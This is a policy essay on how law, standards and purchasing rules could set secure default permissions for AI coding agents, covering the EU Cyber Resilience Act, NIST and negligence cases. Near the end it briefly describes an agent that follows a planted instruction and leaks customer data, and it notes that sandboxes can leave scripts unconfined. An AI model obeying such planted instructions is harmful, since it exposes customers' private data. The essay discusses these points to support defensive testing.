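It is less clear whether the sandbox must be on. Anthropic could argue that Claude Code's approval prompts are enough, and an authority could respond by citing Anthropic's own evidence of approval fatigue. Anthropic could then point to the Codex users who switched to full access.

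Anthropic's argument could still hold under the Act, because the duty depends on risk and so may not force every vendor to turn its sandbox on. But a vendor that leaves it off would have to explain why in documents that an authority can demand, and a poor explanation could lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. OpenClaw's default would be the hardest to explain, because a plain installation ran commands with neither a sandbox nor approval prompts.

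Sandbox makers could face stricter checks than agent makers. Most manufacturers can assess their own products, but the Act puts "hypervisors and container runtime systems" in a class that normally needs an outside assessor. It's unclear whether OpenShell belongs in that class, because it uses containers and virtual machines but mainly applies policies to them. Open-source products can avoid the outside assessment if their makers publish the technical documentation.

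### Who answers for repackaged open-source code

Several companies sell or give away their own versions of OpenClaw, and the Act's definition of a manufacturer seems to cover them. The European Union (2024) defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, "whether for payment, monetisation or free of charge". A company that meets this definition has the duty even if volunteers wrote most of the code.

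The Act sets lighter rules for open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but aren't its manufacturer. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities, but authorities can't fine them.

| What an organisation does | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Publishes free open-source code with no commercial activity | Outside the Act |
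| Runs a foundation that hosts the code for commercial users | Steward, with lighter duties |
| Markets its own version commercially in the EU | Manufacturer, even if the version is free |
| Supplies a special edition only to paying customers | Manufacturer of that edition |
| Offers the free code and sells advice separately | Not a manufacturer because of the advice alone |
| Changes the code for its own internal use | Deployer, with no duty to ship a secure default |

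The rows on paid editions and separate advice follow Sorena's summary of the Commission's March 2026 draft guidance. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the final guidance also generally leaves freely available software outside the Act unless it forms part of a commercial activity.

If Tencent markets QClaw in the EU after December 2027, it will probably be legally responsible for QClaw's default permissions, including any it copied from OpenClaw. The same would apply to NVIDIA and NemoClaw. NVIDIA's donation of OpenShell to the CNCF may make the foundation a steward, but NVIDIA would still have duties for the products it markets itself.

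This could usefully push open-source projects toward safer defaults. OpenClaw's maintainers may have no legal duty to turn on the sandbox, but every company that sells a version in Europe would have a reason to do it. Those companies could each maintain the change separately, or pay someone to make it in the main project, which would also benefit people who use the free version. They could also decide that the work isn't worth it and not sell in Europe.

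### NIST and the power of large buyers

The United States is relying more on voluntary standards. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads it, working with the agency's Information Technology Laboratory and the National Science Foundation.

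ExecutiveGov lists three priorities: "industry-led" standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. NIST also asked the public for information on how to secure agents, though the companies that ship agents have the most data and the most staff to write replies. Such a request gathers opinions and evidence but doesn't bind anyone. None of the three priorities endorses a particular vendor's settings.

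The law firm Pillsbury thinks the initiative could eventually influence what buyers require, how companies vet their suppliers and what supervisors expect in regulated industries. Large buyers have made settings binding before. In 2007 the White House budget office told federal agencies to adopt a common security configuration for Windows XP and Vista. Congress hadn't passed a law about the configuration, but software suppliers that wanted federal customers had to make sure their products worked on computers with those settings.

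The Windows example shows that a purchasing rule can name one vendor's product and specify its settings in detail. However, the government chose stricter settings than Microsoft's defaults. A similar rule for agents might require Codex with its sandbox on and full access locked out, or Claude Code with its sandbox turned on by an administrator.

Insurers and auditors could have a similar effect by asking whether a company's agents run in a sandbox. A bank that sends the same question to all its suppliers can make a setting expected across an industry within a year or two. Because these questionnaires and policies are mostly private, it is hard to tell how many already mention a particular vendor's agent settings, and a small supplier may have to follow a rule it had no chance to comment on.

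### What courts make of common practice

A negligence case could also make a default binding. Suppose the web shop's agent follows a planted instruction and publishes customers' addresses, and the customers sue. Their lawyer could point out that Codex ships with its sandbox on and that the shop ran its agent without one. The shop could reply that it kept the default settings of Claude Code, a widely used product from a leading company.

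Courts generally treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugboats that had no working radios to receive the weather forecast lost their barges in a storm. Most tugs didn't carry radios at the time, but the court still held the owners responsible because radios were cheap and useful. It said a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution.

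By this reasoning, the shop couldn't rely on Anthropic's default alone, and the customers couldn't win just by citing OpenAI's. The two companies' disagreement would help both sides. A court would probably look at how easy the sandbox was to turn on and what the shop knew about the risk. *Amazon v. Perplexity* offers little guidance, because the Ninth Circuit decided whose permission an agent needs and didn't consider which settings a careful vendor would ship.

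### Should vendors' defaults lead?

The best argument for letting vendors lead is that they can act faster. Britain took six years to move from a voluntary code to a ban on shared passwords, even though the problem was simple and well understood. Microsoft added a consent prompt for personal folders within weeks of releasing its experimental agent features.

Vendors also have information that lawmakers lack. Anthropic learned from usage data that people approve prompts too readily. If a legislature had acted when Claude Code launched, it might well have required an approval prompt for every command, and vendors would now have to keep a safeguard they know to be weak. Joel Reidenberg, a law professor, made a more general case for technical rules in *Lex Informatica* (1998). He argued that, unlike laws, they can apply across borders and be enforced automatically, without relying on officials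 to catch violations. He still wanted governments to influence those rules.

Lawrence Lessig, another law professor, made the classic objection in *Code Is Law* (2000). He argued that software regulates people whether or not a government does, so leaving it to private companies only changes who makes the rules. For example, when NVIDIA's first OpenShell policy left out Codex, a Codex user could propose a change but had no right to a decision, whereas a manufacturer that OPSS fines can appeal.

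The largest firms have an advantage under either approach. They write the most widely used defaults and can afford to send engineers to standards meetings, as they do for MCP. Regulation has fixed costs, which are a heavier burden for small companies. In DSIT's survey, 21 of 31 manufacturers had paid for legal advice or planned to, even though most found the security requirements straightforward. Publishing drafts and funding smaller participants would help, but those participants would still have less influence than the largest firms.

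Vendors are least likely to take the lead on security when customers can't judge the product, which is why so few manufacturers improved their default passwords voluntarily. Deployers of AI agents have the same problem, since they can't easily see what a default permission leaves exposed. That is a good reason to set a legal minimum and let vendors work out how to exceed it.

Such a minimum will be harder to write for agents than for passwords. An inspector can buy two cameras and check whether they have the same password. But an agent can have its sandbox on and still let any Python script run outside it, so an inspector who checked only whether the sandbox was on would pass a product with almost no protection. A better test would be to plant an instruction in a bug report, run the agent with its shipped settings, and check whether it leaks the customer list.
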